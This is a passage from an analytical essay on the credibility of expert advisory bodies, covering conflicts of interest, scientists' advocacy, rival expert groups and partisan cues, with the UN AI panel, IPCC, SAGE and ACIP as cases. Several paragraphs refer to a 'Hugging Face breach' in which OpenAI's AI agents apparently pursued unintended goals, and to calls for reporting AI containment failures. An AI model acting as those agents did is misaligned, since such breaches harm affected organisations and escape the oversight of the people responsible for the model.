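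Tucker, Dignum and Ericson (2026) make a related complaint about the panel's brief on the Hugging Face breach. In *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior*, they argue that the panel treated poor security and oversight at OpenAI as a technical puzzle about AI agents' goals. In their view, this shifts blame from the company to the model and makes the model sound more impressive. They would rather hold companies liable, which requires no contested claim about catastrophe. The panel anticipated some of this by attributing the agents' behaviour to "deliberate corporate choices" and discussing civil liability. The two diagnoses are also compatible, because a careless company can train a model that pursues goals nobody intended. Salvaggio (2026), in *How the UN's Scientific Panel Erases Human Responsibility for AI*, also objects that the July report defines AI without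 mentioning the people who design and train it. Readers can judge both complaints from the panel's texts without knowing who funds its members.

Other critics fear that industry ties lead experts to play down the danger. In *The hazard of industry influence on the independent scientific panel* (2024), the Irish Council for Civil Liberties urged the European Commission to vet candidates for the EU's panel closely, because AI companies had invested heavily in "capturing academia". The UN panel includes employees of such companies. Dawn's *UN unveils independent panel on AI* (2026) named Joelle Barral, a senior director at Google DeepMind, among its forty members. When a reporter asked her in September about former AI company employees who had warned of human extinction, she answered that "investing in fear is not that helpful", according to The Straits Times' *UN AI experts warn against ‘apocalyptic’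 rhetoric on risks*.

Barral's job is a poor explanation for her criticism of apocalyptic talk, though anyone who knows her employer could dismiss it as the company line. People with very different interests said much the same thing. Ressa, a journalist, also criticised apocalyptic talk at the same event, and even Bengio, who has warned of catastrophe for years, argued against "shouting very loudly".

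McNeil (2026), in *UN Scientific Panel Warns of AI Concentration, But UN’s Vision Entrenches It*, finds that the UN panel's view of development favours industry. The panel warns that a few companies control AI, but it also wants poorer countries to adopt AI quickly, which would bring those companies more customers. McNeil thinks any choice of what counts as a risk or an opportunity is political, whatever the panel claims about neutrality.

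Tucker and colleagues ask how the panel chose its topics. Its first report gives much more space to frontier AI and catastrophic risk than to inequality and the harms of existing systems, and these priorities match the research of some prominent members. This can happen without dishonesty, since most researchers think their own subject is important. Tucker and colleagues also point out that the panel criticises developers for testing their own systems but relies heavily on evidence from developers and people close to them. Declarations of interest wouldn't fix either problem, but an account of how the panel ranked its topics and weighed its sources might.

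Accusations of both alarmism and complacency don't show that the panel is unbiased. It could still be either, or it could be alarmist about extinction and complacent about market power.

The panel may also get blamed for other people's industry ties. The week its first report came out, Axios revealed that the UN and its telecommunications agency were forming a separate AI for Good Global Commission. Common Dreams' *UN Creates 'AI for Good' Commission—Full of Big Tech Execs* lists the heads of Amazon and Nvidia and a co-founder of Anthropic among the commission's members. Someone who half-remembers that story could easily think these executives sit on the panel.

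### Whether a panel can do without industry experts

The usual defence of industry ties is that too few people without them understand frontier AI. A handful of companies own the most capable models and decide which outsiders may examine them. A panel with no members who had trained such a model could make mistakes that an engineer would catch at once.

United Nations University (2025) recommends that scientific panels use insights from the private sector while avoiding conflicts of interest, though doing both is difficult. Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI Input* (2025) proposes that an expert committee draft the panel's annual report and that a separate advisory council be able to review it, to balance scientific independence with political legitimacy. The panel could similarly let people from industry comment on drafts but not write them.

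The European Commission found 60 experts willing to serve without a job or contract with a model provider, so the shortage of independent experts is not total. But the rule against such ties applies only while they serve. A ban on everyone who had ever worked for an AI company or taken a grant from one would leave far fewer candidates, and probably fewer who knew how the models work.

### Disclosure and recusal elsewhere

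The European Medicines Agency, which assesses medicines for the EU, has some of the strictest conflict-of-interest rules. It publishes its experts' declarations of interests in a searchable database and limits what each person may do. An employee of a drug company can't assess medicines, most past ties count for three years, and someone who led the development of a medicine may never assess it. The agency can still hear a conflicted expert as a witness, who answers questions but doesn't join the final discussion or vote.

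| Body | Who can read the declarations | What happens when an expert has a conflict |
|---|---|---|
| European Medicines Agency | Anyone | The agency limits or ends the expert's role |
| EU scientific panel | Anyone | Nobody may serve while working for a model provider |
| World Health Organization | Its staff, who disclose interests around meetings and in reports | Staff can limit the expert's part or exclude the expert |
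| IPCC | Vice-chairs and a standing committee | They resolve it in confidence |
| UN AI panel | Not the public | The panel had published no procedure by July 2026 |

Secrecy about its advisers' ties to industry exposed the World Health Organization (WHO) to suspicion after the 2009 swine flu pandemic. In *WHO and the pandemic flu "conspiracies"* (2010), Cohen and Carter reported that scientists who helped write the WHO's pandemic guidance had done paid work for drug companies that stood to gain from it, and that the WHO had not made this public. The suspicion had been in the news for about a year by the time an independent review committee reported in 2011. The committee found that commercial interests hadn't influenced the WHO's decisions, but it criticised how the organisation had handled disclosure.

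The IPCC may face a similar problem. National Herald's *IPCC authors linked to Saudi Aramco, fossil fuel interests* relays a 2026 Guardian investigation into the 223 lead authors working on the IPCC's next volume on cutting emissions. The Guardian found 20 cases of strong concern, 11 of them linked to Saudi Arabia. Two of the authors work for the oil company Saudi Aramco, and the IPCC lists one of them under a British university where he has an honorary post. One of the seven vice-chairs, who help to check authors' declarations, advises the Saudi energy ministry and represents the country in climate negotiations. The cases without a Saudi link included ties to environmental campaigning and sustainable finance, so the possible biases don't all favour the same side.

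As of March 2026, the IPCC's conflict-of-interest committee had reported no conflicts among the authors. The IPCC said the vice-chairs had resolved every potential conflict before it reached the committee. It also argued that large, diverse teams write its conclusions and that no single author, institution or country determines them. The second point is a fair answer to worries about one biased author, but a weaker one if many authors on the same chapter share an interest.

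According to National Herald, the Guardian's findings concern who the authors are and who they work for. They don't show that anyone has distorted the science, and one author denied having any conflict. But the IPCC can't show how it resolved the cases because it keeps the details confidential, citing data protection law. That reason is hard to accept when the European Medicines Agency publishes its experts' declarations of interests under the EU's strict rules on personal data.

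Publishing declarations also has drawbacks. An honest expert who declares a consultancy gives critics the kind of fact that did so much damage in the experiment by Barnes and colleagues. Disclosure may even make advice worse. In *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (2005), Cain, Loewenstein and Moore had people estimate the value of a jar of coins with help from advisers, some of whom earned more if the estimate was too high. When these advisers had to disclose this incentive, they exaggerated more, and the people they advised didn't discount the advice enough to make up for it.

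Recusal avoids some charges of bias by removing the expert from the decision. If the UN AI panel copied the European Medicines Agency's witness role, a Google DeepMind employee could explain to the panel how companies train their models but take no part in drafting its assessment of DeepMind's safeguards.

### Evaluators whom the companies choose

Oversight bodies face a stronger form of the same suspicion because they judge particular companies. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI and Anthropic Want Outside AI Safety Checks* (2026) reports that both companies want outside checks on their models but are selecting the evaluators themselves. This can weaken the checks even if nobody takes a bribe, because a company can choose an evaluator with milder methods, and an evaluator that wants to be invited back has a reason to word its findings gently.

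Evidence from pollution auditing suggests that the concern is justified. In the Indian state of Gujarat, factories hired and paid the auditors who measured their pollution. Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors*, ran an experiment with 473 plants. For some of the plants, they assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and had other people repeat some of the measurements. These auditors were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant met the pollution limit, and the plants went on to pollute less.

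AI companies could pay into a similar fund, and a second evaluator could repeat some of the tests. Random assignment would be harder, because few organisations can test a frontier model. There is also no agreed way to measure most of the dangers, so lenient evaluators would be harder to catch.

Existing bodies meet only part of this standard. METR has said it doesn't take payment from developers for its evaluations, but it has accepted free access and computing credits. The British government funds AISI, which removes the financial tie to developers. Both still need the developers' consent to test unreleased models.

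These weaknesses can also affect an advisory body that uses the evaluators' work. The UN AI panel's brief on the Hugging Face breach cites an investigation by METR, which presumably needed OpenAI's cooperation to study what the agents had done. A reader who suspects METR of going easy on OpenAI has some reason to doubt the brief, even if no panel member has ties to OpenAI.

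## Advisers who campaign and rival expert groups

An adviser with no financial ties can still look biased if she publicly argues for a particular policy. Many of the scientists who know frontier AI best do this, and one of them leads the two most prominent assessments of the technology.

### The honest broker and the advocate

In *The Honest Broker* (2007), the American political scientist Roger Pielke Jr. describes four kinds of scientific adviser by how each would respond to a visitor asking where to eat. An "issue advocate" tries to talk the visitor into one restaurant. An "honest broker of policy alternatives" gives her a guide to all of them so she can choose by her own taste and budget. A "science arbiter" only answers factual questions, such as which places are open, and a "pure scientist" explains nutrition and leaves the choice to her.

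Pielke considers advocacy a normal part of democracy, but he objects to stealth advocacy, in which a scientist argues for a policy while claiming only to report the science. He also thinks a committee makes a better honest broker than one person does, because members with different views will think of different options.

Pielke says the right role depends on the dispute. When a tornado is approaching, everybody wants to survive, so a scientist who says where it is heading has nearly settled what to do. In an argument about abortion, no comparable fact would settle the matter. AI policy includes both kinds of dispute. Nearly everyone wants to stop AI agents from breaking into hospital computers, but people can agree on the size of a catastrophic risk and still disagree about how much economic growth to give up to reduce it.

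By these definitions, the International AI Safety Report and the UN AI panel are mostly science arbiters, since neither recommends policies. An honest broker would also set out the main policy options and their drawbacks.

### Bengio's two roles

Bengio, who leads both assessments, is also an advocate. He signed the pause letter and the statement on extinction in 2023, and a call to ban superintelligence in 2025.

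Yoshua Bengio's roles as adviser and campaigner came close together in September 2026. On 21 September, at an event with other members of the UN panel, he wanted people to separate what scientists know about AI risks from what they can only "plausibly extrapolate", according to The Straits Times. Two days later he addressed the UN Security Council. *Professor Yoshua Bengio's speech at the UN Security Council* calls the dangers "real and imminent" and argues that governments should license frontier AI as they do medicines and aviation, and that developers should be required to carry liability insurance. He acknowledged that the future is uncertain and debated, but he presented licensing as a necessity rather than one option among several. He didn't mention the panel or claim to speak for it.

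The case against combining these roles is that readers can't easily separate them. The UN panel may not prescribe policy, but a delegate who reads its warning about inadequate safeguards may already have heard its co-chair say what governments should do next. Bengio has told the Security Council that the dangers are imminent, so he would find it awkward to publish an International AI Safety Report that found otherwise. Sceptical researchers might also decline to work under him, which would make the report more one-sided.

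In its 2010 review of the IPCC, the InterAcademy Council noted that critics had accused the panel's leaders of advocating specific climate policies. The council warned that straying into advocacy could only hurt the IPCC's credibility, and recommended rules on who may speak for the panel and how.

The counterargument is that silence would be worse. If Bengio stopped speaking in public, he would presumably keep the same views, but readers of his reports would know less about them. He would also leave the public debate to company heads and to campaigners who know less about AI. And if he believes a catastrophe is likely without new laws, it's hard to see why chairing a panel should oblige him to keep quiet.

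The chemist Sherwood Rowland is a precedent for an outspoken scientist serving on an influential panel. He and Mario Molina discovered in 1974 that chlorofluorocarbons could destroy the ozone layer, and he campaigned for years to ban them. He then served on the Ozone Trends Panel, which reported in March 1988 that ozone was declining. Later that month DuPont, the largest manufacturer, said it would stop making the chemicals. Rowland's campaigning evidently didn't discredit the panel, though the panel had many other members, and other scientists could check its measurements more easily than anyone can check a forecast about AI.

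The case for speaking out is convincing as a defence of scientists' right to campaign, but weaker as a defence of one campaigner leading both assessments, since somebody else could chair one.

### Experiments on advocacy

Kotcher and colleagues (2017), in *Does Engagement in Advocacy Hurt the Credibility of Scientists?*, showed each of 1,235 Americans one of six statements by a fictional climate scientist. The statements ranged from reporting a finding, to calling for action in general, to supporting a specific policy. Only one, a call to build more nuclear power plants, clearly reduced his credibility, and none changed trust in climate scientists as a group.

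Another of the six statements called for limits on carbon dioxide from power plants, which is just as specific as a call for new reactors. So readers probably didn't punish him for being specific, and may have disliked nuclear power. But the experiment had only about 200 readers per statement, so it could easily have missed a penalty smaller than a quarter of a standard deviation.

Posts that reveal a scientist's politics seem to do more harm. In *Politicized Scientists* (Alabrese, Capozza and Garg, 2024), a representative sample of 1,700 Americans rated invented academics whose profiles included political posts based on real tweets. Respondents found strongly Republican scientists 39% less credible than neutral ones, and strongly Democratic scientists 11% less credible. The penalties for moderate Republicans and moderate Democrats were 9% and 7%. A second sample of 2,000 showed the same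 pattern.

Much of the credibility penalty came from readers with opposing politics. Democrats rated neutral and Democratic scientists about equally but trusted Republican ones less. Republicans preferred moderately Republican scientists to neutral ones. In a further experiment, economists who merely shared research on a politically charged topic lost credibility with readers whose politics the research contradicted. So a scientist can lose credibility without stating any opinion. However, the 128 scientists whom Alabrese and colleagues surveyed expected a larger penalty than the experiments found.

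Open support for a candidate can affect trust in other scientists too. The journal Nature endorsed Joe Biden for US president in 2020. In an experiment with about 4,260 Americans, Zhang (2023), *Political endorsement by Nature and trust in scientific expertise during COVID-19*, told some participants about the endorsement and others about the journal's new design. Trump supporters who learned of the endorsement thought Nature much less well informed and more biased, and their requests for its articles on Covid vaccines fell by more than a third. They also trusted scientists in general less. Biden supporters' trust barely changed, and there was little evidence that the endorsement changed anyone's opinion of the candidates.

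In *The Honest Broker versus the Epistocrat*, Post and Bienzeisler (2024) varied how a scientist argued for a policy while keeping the policy the same. They ran three experiments in Germany, on school closures during the pandemic (1,987 participants), domestic flights (1,983) and wolves near homes (1,961). Each participant read a short news item about a fictional professor. In the "epistocrat" version, he said that his findings left no doubt and that politicians must listen to the science. In the "honest broker" version, he said that the same findings were a good reason for the same policy, but that society had to weigh them against other concerns.

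The table shows how much more readers trusted the honest broker than the epistocrat, in points on a seven-point scale. The last column, calculated from the regression results, is for readers whose views were one standard deviation more opposed to his advice than average.

| What the scientist recommended | All readers | Readers opposed to the advice |
|---|---|---|
| Keep schools open | +0.03 | +0.28 |
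| Close schools | +0.15 | No significant gain |
| Continue domestic flights | +0.44 | +0.81 |
| Ban domestic flights | +0.38 | +0.56 |
| Allow wolves to be shot | +0.45 | +0.72 |
| Protect wolves | +0.37 | +0.58 |

The modest style helped the scientist most among people who disliked the advice. It rarely hurt him among those who liked the advice, although supporters of open schools trusted him about 0.2 points less. For flights and wolves, Post and Bienzeisler describe the gains among opponents as 0.51 to 0.76 standard deviations, but those figures are close to the raw differences in points. Dividing by the spread of the ratings gives about 0.4 to 0.6 standard deviations. The effects were weakest for schools, which Germans had already argued about for a year. Opinions of a scientist as well known as Bengio may be just as hard to change.

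Unlike Pielke's "honest broker", who sets out several policies, the one in this experiment favours a single policy. He is closer to an advocate who admits that other people may reasonably weigh things differently. Every participant read some policy advice, so the results show how an adviser should argue for a policy, not whether she should argue for one at all. Post and Bienzeisler also didn't measure whether readers came to support the policy. The epistocrat may have been more persuasive. If so, a scientist who thinks disaster is close might accept the loss of trust.

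In most of these experiments, the penalty depends on whether the audience already disagrees. Americans' ratings of AI scientists in early 2025 depended little on ideology, so Bengio's speech may not have hurt him much with the general public. It may have hurt him more with people who oppose regulation, including officials in Washington whose cooperation would help the panel. He could probably reduce that damage by saying that licensing would slow some useful products and that governments have to decide whether the extra safety is worth it.

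### SAGE and Independent SAGE

A scientist who thinks the official advisers are too timid or too secretive can also set up a rival group. The best-known recent example comes from Britain during the Covid pandemic.

The Scientific Advisory Group for Emergencies (SAGE) advises the British government in a crisis. The government's chief scientific adviser, Patrick Vallance, and the chief medical officer, Chris Whitty, led its first meeting on Covid on 22 January 2020. Ministers soon began saying they were "following the science", but the public couldn't see the minutes or find out who attended. In April Vallance told MPs that the government was following security advice in withholding the names, and that this also protected the scientists from lobbying. Later that month the Guardian revealed that Dominic Cummings, the prime minister's chief political adviser, had been at SAGE meetings. The public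 had no way to check whether he had influenced the advice.

David King, who had held Vallance's job from 2000 to 2007, responded by forming Independent SAGE, a group of about a dozen scientists. The group streamed its first meeting online on 4 May 2020, then gave regular public briefings and answered questions from journalists and the public.

The new group, Independent SAGE, also recommended policies. In late May it warned that 1 June was too soon to reopen schools in England, whereas SAGE had given ministers estimates for several ways of reopening and left the choice to them. In July it called for a strategy of eliminating the virus. In Pielke's terms, SAGE was a science arbiter, and Independent SAGE was an advocate whose name made it sound like a more trustworthy arbiter. The name also caused confusion, especially because a few scientists, such as the psychologists Susan Michie and Stephen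 Reicher, belonged to Independent SAGE while advising one of SAGE's subgroups.

SAGE became more open soon after its rival appeared. The government published a list of SAGE's participants on 4 May, the day Independent SAGE first met, and began publishing the minutes at the end of that month. However, Vallance had already said in late April, after pressure from MPs and the press, that the names would be published. Independent SAGE probably made it harder for the government to go back to secrecy, but nobody can tell how much sooner the minutes appeared because of it.

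The evidence on trust is weaker still. The Reuters Institute reported in *Trust in UK government and news media COVID-19 information down* (2020) that the share of people in the UK who trusted the government for information about Covid fell from 67% in April to 48% in late May, while trust in scientists and doctors stayed high. So the public didn't turn against experts in the weeks when a rival group first challenged the official one. But the rival group's launch was a small event compared with the news that Cummings had travelled across England during lockdown. That news probably explains part of the fall in trust in the government. The survey also didn't ask about SAGE.

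*Open science communication* (2022), by McKee and other members of Independent SAGE, presents the group's first year as a model of how to talk to the public. The members know firsthand what the group did, but they aren't neutral judges of its effects. To find out whether the rivalry damaged SAGE, researchers would have had to ask people about both groups by name and compare those who had heard of the dispute with those who hadn't, ideally in an experiment.

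The British case suggests that a rival is most persuasive when it offers something the official body refuses to provide. King could attack SAGE for hiding its membership only while the membership was secret. The UN AI panel publishes its members' names but not their declarations of interests or an account of where they disagree, so a rival that published both would have an advantage.

The UN panel and the International AI Safety Report draw on much of the same research and have Bengio in common. They therefore don't check each other as two separately led groups could, and a government shouldn't count their agreement as two independent opinions.

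### What the AI open letters ask for

AI has no close equivalent of Independent SAGE. Scientists and company employees who want to go beyond the official assessments have mostly written open letters, which need no staff or meetings and can attract thousands of signatures.

| Letter | Who signed | What they wanted | Role for expert bodies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pause letter, March 2023 | Researchers, executives and many others | A pause of at least six months in training the most powerful systems | Outside experts to oversee shared safety rules |
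| Statement on extinction, May 2023 | Hundreds of scientists and executives | Priority for the risk of extinction from AI | None stated |
| Superintelligence statement, October 2025 | More than 50,000 people | A ban until there is scientific consensus on safety and strong public support | Somebody has to judge the consensus |
| Pacing the Frontier, July 2026 | More than 1,200 employees of AI companies | US support for international work on ways to slow AI development | None named |
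| Letter on containment, October 2026 | More than 400 scientists | Common containment standards and public records of failures | A new international body |

The signatories of the superintelligence statement include five Nobel laureates and political figures from the left and the right, according to CAIS's *AI Safety Newsletter 65*. They want the ban to last until there is "broad scientific consensus" that developers can proceed safely. If governments adopted that rule, a panel that reported on scientific opinion would in effect decide whether the ban ended. Companies and campaigners would then have much more reason to fight over the panel's membership and the wording of its reports.

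The letter Pacing the Frontier is unusual because its signatories work for the companies that would have to slow down. They published it on 28 July 2026, a week after OpenAI disclosed its part in the Hugging Face breach. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, reported that the signatories include Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. A copy of the launch-day list (akrolsmir, 2026, *Pacing the Frontier*) has 1,134 entries, including 533 from Anthropic, 330 from OpenAI, 191 from Google and 62 from Meta. Nearly a quarter are anonymous. OpenAI and Anthropic also endorsed the letter as companies.

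The open letter from frontier lab employees drew an impressive number of signatures, but they don't show what most employees think. *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the*, a blog post by thezvi that reproduces the letter, includes an estimate that 9.8% of Anthropic's employees had signed by that evening, compared with 3.3% at OpenAI and 1.9% at Google. Some employees who didn't sign may have disagreed with the letter, and others may never have seen it.

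The signatories want the US government to support an international effort to develop the "technical and governance tools" needed to slow the whole frontier, which they say the world lacks. They don't ask anyone to slow down yet, and they say that competition stops any company or country from doing so alone. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, had also said after the breach that "we may have to pace the rate of AI development".

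Such a cautious request could attract people with very different views, and The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* points out that the signatories disagree. In the comments that 70 of them left, an Anthropic engineer says the present pace isn't dangerous yet, while an OpenAI researcher fears every future without a negotiated slowdown soon. Another Anthropic employee wants binding regulation now. An OpenAI employee who signed with mixed feelings is wary of how governments might use the technology.

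Nate Soares thinks the wording is too soft. He objects that "emerging risks" could mean either today's security failures or the end of humanity, so readers and signatories may understand it differently. thezvi agrees that the ambiguity is deliberate but defends it as necessary to get so many important people to sign. The UN AI panel faces the same tradeoff when it writes "broad consensus". The letter is more informative in one respect, though, because the signatories' public comments show where some of them differ, whereas the panel's members have published no such statements.

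The letter may compete with the UN panel for attention and for the role of telling governments what matters, because more than a thousand insiders who say they are worried make a better news story than forty experts with a long report. It came out four weeks after the panel's first report but doesn't mention the panel, and it directs its request to Washington, not the UN. It doesn't compete with the official bodies over evidence, since it contains no assessment that could contradict theirs. It says it would build on "work already underway to monitor frontier model releases", which could include CAISSI's testing.

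In his speech to the Security Council, Bengio disputed one of the letter's main claims without naming the letter. He told governments not to accept that companies are trapped in a race, and said the companies could slow down if they chose. A panel could set out the evidence on whether one company can afford to slow down while its rivals don't, which is partly an economic question, but after this speech readers may suspect that its co-chair has already decided the answer.

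The letter of 13 October 2026 offers official bodies more direct support. Riehl (2026) reports in *Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio join 400 scientists calling for international AI regulator* that the signatories want companies to report every containment failure to an international body, which would eventually publish the reports. That would give the UN panel evidence that doesn't depend on what developers choose to disclose. But because Bengio signed the letter, opponents of the new body can say that the panel's co-chair has lobbied for it, and they may discount whatever the panel writes about containment.

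## When politicians take sides for or against experts

Scientists who campaign lose trust mainly among people who already disagree with them. But most people start with no opinion of a scientific panel, and many of them then adopt a politician's opinion.

### How an elite cue works

An elite cue is a statement by a politician or other prominent figure that people use to form their own opinions. Suppose a voter who has never heard of the UN AI panel sees a senator she has voted for call it a waste of money. She won't read the panel's report, but she knows that the senator usually agrees with her, so she guesses that she would dislike the panel too if she looked into it. The next time the panel is in the news, she already has an opinion. If a senator from the other party had made the same attack, she might have ignored it or even come to like the panel more.

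Political scientists explain in two ways why a voter adopts her party's view of an expert panel. Either she is saving time by relying on somebody who shares her aims, or she is loyal to her party and looks for reasons to think it's right. Good information about the panel might change her mind if she is only saving time, but she may find a way to dismiss it if she is loyal.

It is sensible for a voter to rely on a politician who has studied the subject and shares her goals, but not on one who knows no more about an expert panel than she does or who gains from discrediting it.

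Politicians' cues can divide the public without changing its average trust in experts. Suppose 100 people all rate their trust in a panel at 50 out of 100, and then a politician attacks the panel. Trust falls to 30 among his 40 supporters, rises to 70 among his 40 opponents in reaction, and stays at 50 among the other 20, who don't notice the attack. Average trust is still 50, but trust now depends on party, which is what "politicisation" means. Polls can detect this only if they report results by party.

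### Experiments with praise and criticism

The best evidence on international bodies comes from *Legitimacy Politics* (Dellmuth and Tallberg, 2023), which reports survey experiments on whether prominent speakers can change people's confidence in organisations such as the UN.

The experiment that compared the most kinds of speaker surveyed 9,673 people in Germany, the UK and the US in January 2015. Participants read a short statement that praised or criticised an organisation, either for how democratic it was or for how well it solved problems. The statement came from national governments, non-governmental organisations (NGOs) or the organisation itself. A control group read no statement. Everyone then rated their confidence in the organisation from 0 to 10. They did this for up to four organisations, including the UN and the International Monetary Fund (IMF).

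Praise raised confidence by 0.24 points on average and criticism lowered it by 0.28. NGOs and governments moved opinion about equally, though in the US the government had more influence than NGOs or the organisations themselves. Confidence didn't change significantly when organisations praised themselves, but it fell when they admitted faults. It made no difference whether the speaker talked about democracy or results.

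Dellmuth and Tallberg conclude that criticism has more effect than praise, but the evidence for this is thin. The estimated effects are close (0.28 and 0.24), and the significance test shows only that praise and criticism have different effects, not that one effect is larger. For NGOs and governments, praise moved opinion slightly more. The asymmetry comes from organisations' statements about themselves, so the safer conclusion is that a body can do little for its reputation by praising itself and needs others to praise it.

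The results for governments fit the theory of cues well. A government's criticism lowered confidence only among people who supported a party in power, and it had more effect on those who trusted the government. In the US in 2015, those people were mostly Democrats. If the pattern still holds, an attack by the Trump administration on the UN AI panel would mostly affect Republicans. It might not affect many of them, because governments' criticism of the UN had no significant effect when analysed separately from criticism of the other organisations.

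Dellmuth and Tallberg's *Communication by Domestic Elites* (2023), a chapter of the same book, describes a second pair of experiments, on political parties. In May 2019, about 2,000 Americans and 2,000 Germans read about NATO funding and about refugees under a UN convention. A control group read only background facts. Other participants also read the main arguments on each side and where the major parties stood, and some of these were told either that the parties were close together or that they were far apart.

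American Democrats who learned that their party supported the work of NATO and the UN gained about 0.9 points of confidence in NATO and 0.5 in the UN. Republicans' confidence fell significantly only for NATO, and Germans hardly reacted. Dellmuth and Tallberg attribute the difference between the countries to polarisation, since a party's position is more informative when the other party clearly disagrees. With only two countries, other explanations are possible. The groups who learned the parties' positions also read arguments that the control group didn't see, so some of the effect may come from the arguments.

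The experiments moved opinion of the IMF more easily than opinion of the UN's climate convention, which people had already heard politicians argue about for years. Opinion of the UN AI panel should therefore be easy to move in either direction, because the panel is too new to have been debated for long. Because it carries the UN's name, the panel may also have started with part of the partisan gap in opinion of the UN. Democrats in the 2019 survey rated the UN 2.8 points higher than Republicans did on an 11-point scale.

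### Climate science, where the split took decades

Republicans and Democrats in the United States used to agree more about climate science. In 1988 George H. W. Bush, a Republican, campaigned for president on a promise to fight the greenhouse effect. Ten years later, Gallup found that nearly half of each party's supporters thought the effects of global warming had already begun. By 2008, about three-quarters of Democrats thought so, but only about four in ten Republicans did.

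In the autumn of 1997, before the Kyoto conference, President Clinton's administration campaigned for a climate treaty and opponents campaigned against it. Krosnick, Holbrook and Visser surveyed Americans before and after this debate (*The impact of the fall 1997 debate about global warming on American public opinion*, 2000). Average opinion hardly changed, but strong Democrats moved towards the administration's view and strong Republicans away from it, much like the 100 people in the example above.

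These figures describe beliefs about warming, but trust in the scientists eventually divided the same way. In 2016 the Pew Research Center found that 70% of liberal Democrats had a lot of trust in climate scientists to give full and accurate information about the causes of climate change, compared with 15% of conservative Republicans. There seems to be no regular polling on that question going back to the 1980s, so it's uncertain whether people stopped trusting the scientists because they rejected the conclusion or the other way round.

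Researchers give several explanations for the split. In *Defeating Kyoto* (2003), McCright and Dunlap describe how conservative think tanks promoted sceptical scientists to Congress and the press in the 1990s. In *Shifting public opinion on climate change* (2012), Brulle, Carmichael and Jenkins found that politicians' positions and the state of the economy affected public concern most between 2002 and 2010, while new scientific information had very little effect.

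Merkley and Stecula's *Party Cues in the News* (2021) combined nearly 200 polls from 1986 to 2014 with an analysis of news coverage, and found that Republican scepticism about climate change tracked what Democratic politicians said about it more closely than what Republican politicians said. Democrats such as Al Gore talked about climate change a lot, and many Republicans seem to have concluded that it was a Democratic cause. A survey experiment with 3,000 Americans gave this explanation some further support. If it's right, praise from one party's politicians can hurt scientists' standing with the other party's voters as much as an attack can, and a panel can't prevent that by refusing to take sides.

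### The vaccine committee, where it took months

The Advisory Committee on Immunization Practices (ACIP) advises the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) on who should get which vaccines. Since 1964, US vaccine policy has gone through this committee first (Owermohle, Christensen and Tirrell, *Federal vaccine panel in disarray after judge blocks changes*, 2026). Insurers and some states use the resulting policy to decide which vaccines to cover.

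In June 2025 the health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., who had criticised vaccines for two decades, dismissed all 17 members of the US vaccine advisory committee. He called the committee a "rubber stamp for industry profit-taking agendas" and said a clean sweep would restore public confidence. Two days later he named the first replacements, many of them also critics of vaccines.

The new committee soon departed from the old one's advice. In December 2025 it voted against recommending hepatitis B vaccination at birth for every baby. In January 2026 the health department cut the list of recommended childhood vaccines without waiting for the committee to vote. Medical societies objected publicly and gave parents different advice, and several sued.

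Their lawsuit, with the American Academy of Pediatrics, the main professional body for US children's doctors, as lead plaintiff, succeeded at first. On 16 March 2026 Judge Brian Murphy suspended 13 of Kennedy's appointments and all the new committee's votes, according to the academy's *Federal Judge Blocks Immunization Schedule Changes, Stays ACIP Member Appointments* (2026). Murphy wrote that only six of the fifteen members seemed to have meaningful experience with vaccines. The administration's lawyers attributed the changes to different readings of the vaccine data, according to NPR's *Federal judge halts RFK Jr.'s changes to children's vaccine policies* (2026).

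In polls by Axios and Ipsos, 71% of Americans trusted the federal government's childhood vaccine recommendations in June 2025, the month of the dismissals, but only 60% did in March 2026. Trust fell most among Democrats, from 81% to 66%, but it also fell among Republicans and independents, according to Scientific American's *Americans’ trust in federal vaccine recommendations declines markedly under Trump*. The second poll came before the court's ruling, as CIDRAP's *Trust in federal government drops when it comes to childhood vaccines* points out, so the judge's criticism can't explain the drop.

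Many people switched their trust to the medical societies or already preferred them. In the March poll, 35% had more confidence in the pediatricians' guidelines and 8% in the CDC's. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Americans more likely to accept guidance from AMA than CDC* reports a similar result from late November 2025. If the CDC and the American Medical Association (AMA) disagreed about vaccine safety, 35% of Americans would be more likely to accept the AMA's view and 16% the CDC's. Both Republicans and Democrats preferred the AMA. Only adults under 30 leaned towards the CDC, by 24% to 19%.

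Party loyalty doesn't easily explain the Republican answers. A Republican administration had remade the committee and defended the result, so its supporters had reason to trust the new advice more, but their trust in federal recommendations declined a little. CIDRAP's *Poll shows Americans trust AMA over CDC when it comes to vaccines* suggests that the parties lost confidence in the CDC at different times, Republicans over mask and vaccine mandates during the pandemic and Democrats after the agency changed its website to give credence to a link between vaccines and autism. On that reading, the takeover drove away people who still trusted the CDC without winning back its critics.

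None of these polls asked about ACIP by name. Between June and March the government also changed the CDC's website and the vaccine schedule, so nobody can say how much of the 11-point fall came from replacing the committee. If Murphy was right about the new members' experience, people who stopped relying on federal advice and asked a pediatrician instead were lowering their trust in response to a real change in the committee.

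### Attacking a panel and taking it over

Kennedy argued for years that ACIP's members served the drug industry, then used his office to replace them. Such criticism can change what people think of a panel, but it doesn't alter the panel's reports, and the panel can reply. Replacing the members does change the reports, and anyone who hasn't followed the news is misled because the panel keeps its name and old reputation.

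The timing suggests that Kennedy's control of the committee damaged trust more than his arguments against vaccines did. He had spent twenty years attacking vaccines, and 71% of Americans still trusted federal recommendations in the month he dismissed the committee. Within nine months, that share had fallen by 11 points. The two effects are hard to separate, because Kennedy also became far more prominent when he took office and continued to make his arguments while he was making appointments.

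A panel can answer criticism with evidence or by publishing its members' interests, but to resist a takeover it needs rules on appointments and somebody who can enforce them. Your Local Epidemiologist's *A win for your access to vaccines, federal accountability, and health*, a newsletter that welcomed Murphy's ruling, lists the rules the court relied on. Several federal laws tie insurance and other benefits to ACIP's recommendations, so the government couldn't simply bypass it. The Federal Advisory Committee Act requires advisory committees to be "fairly balanced", and the government has to give reasons when it abandons an established procedure.

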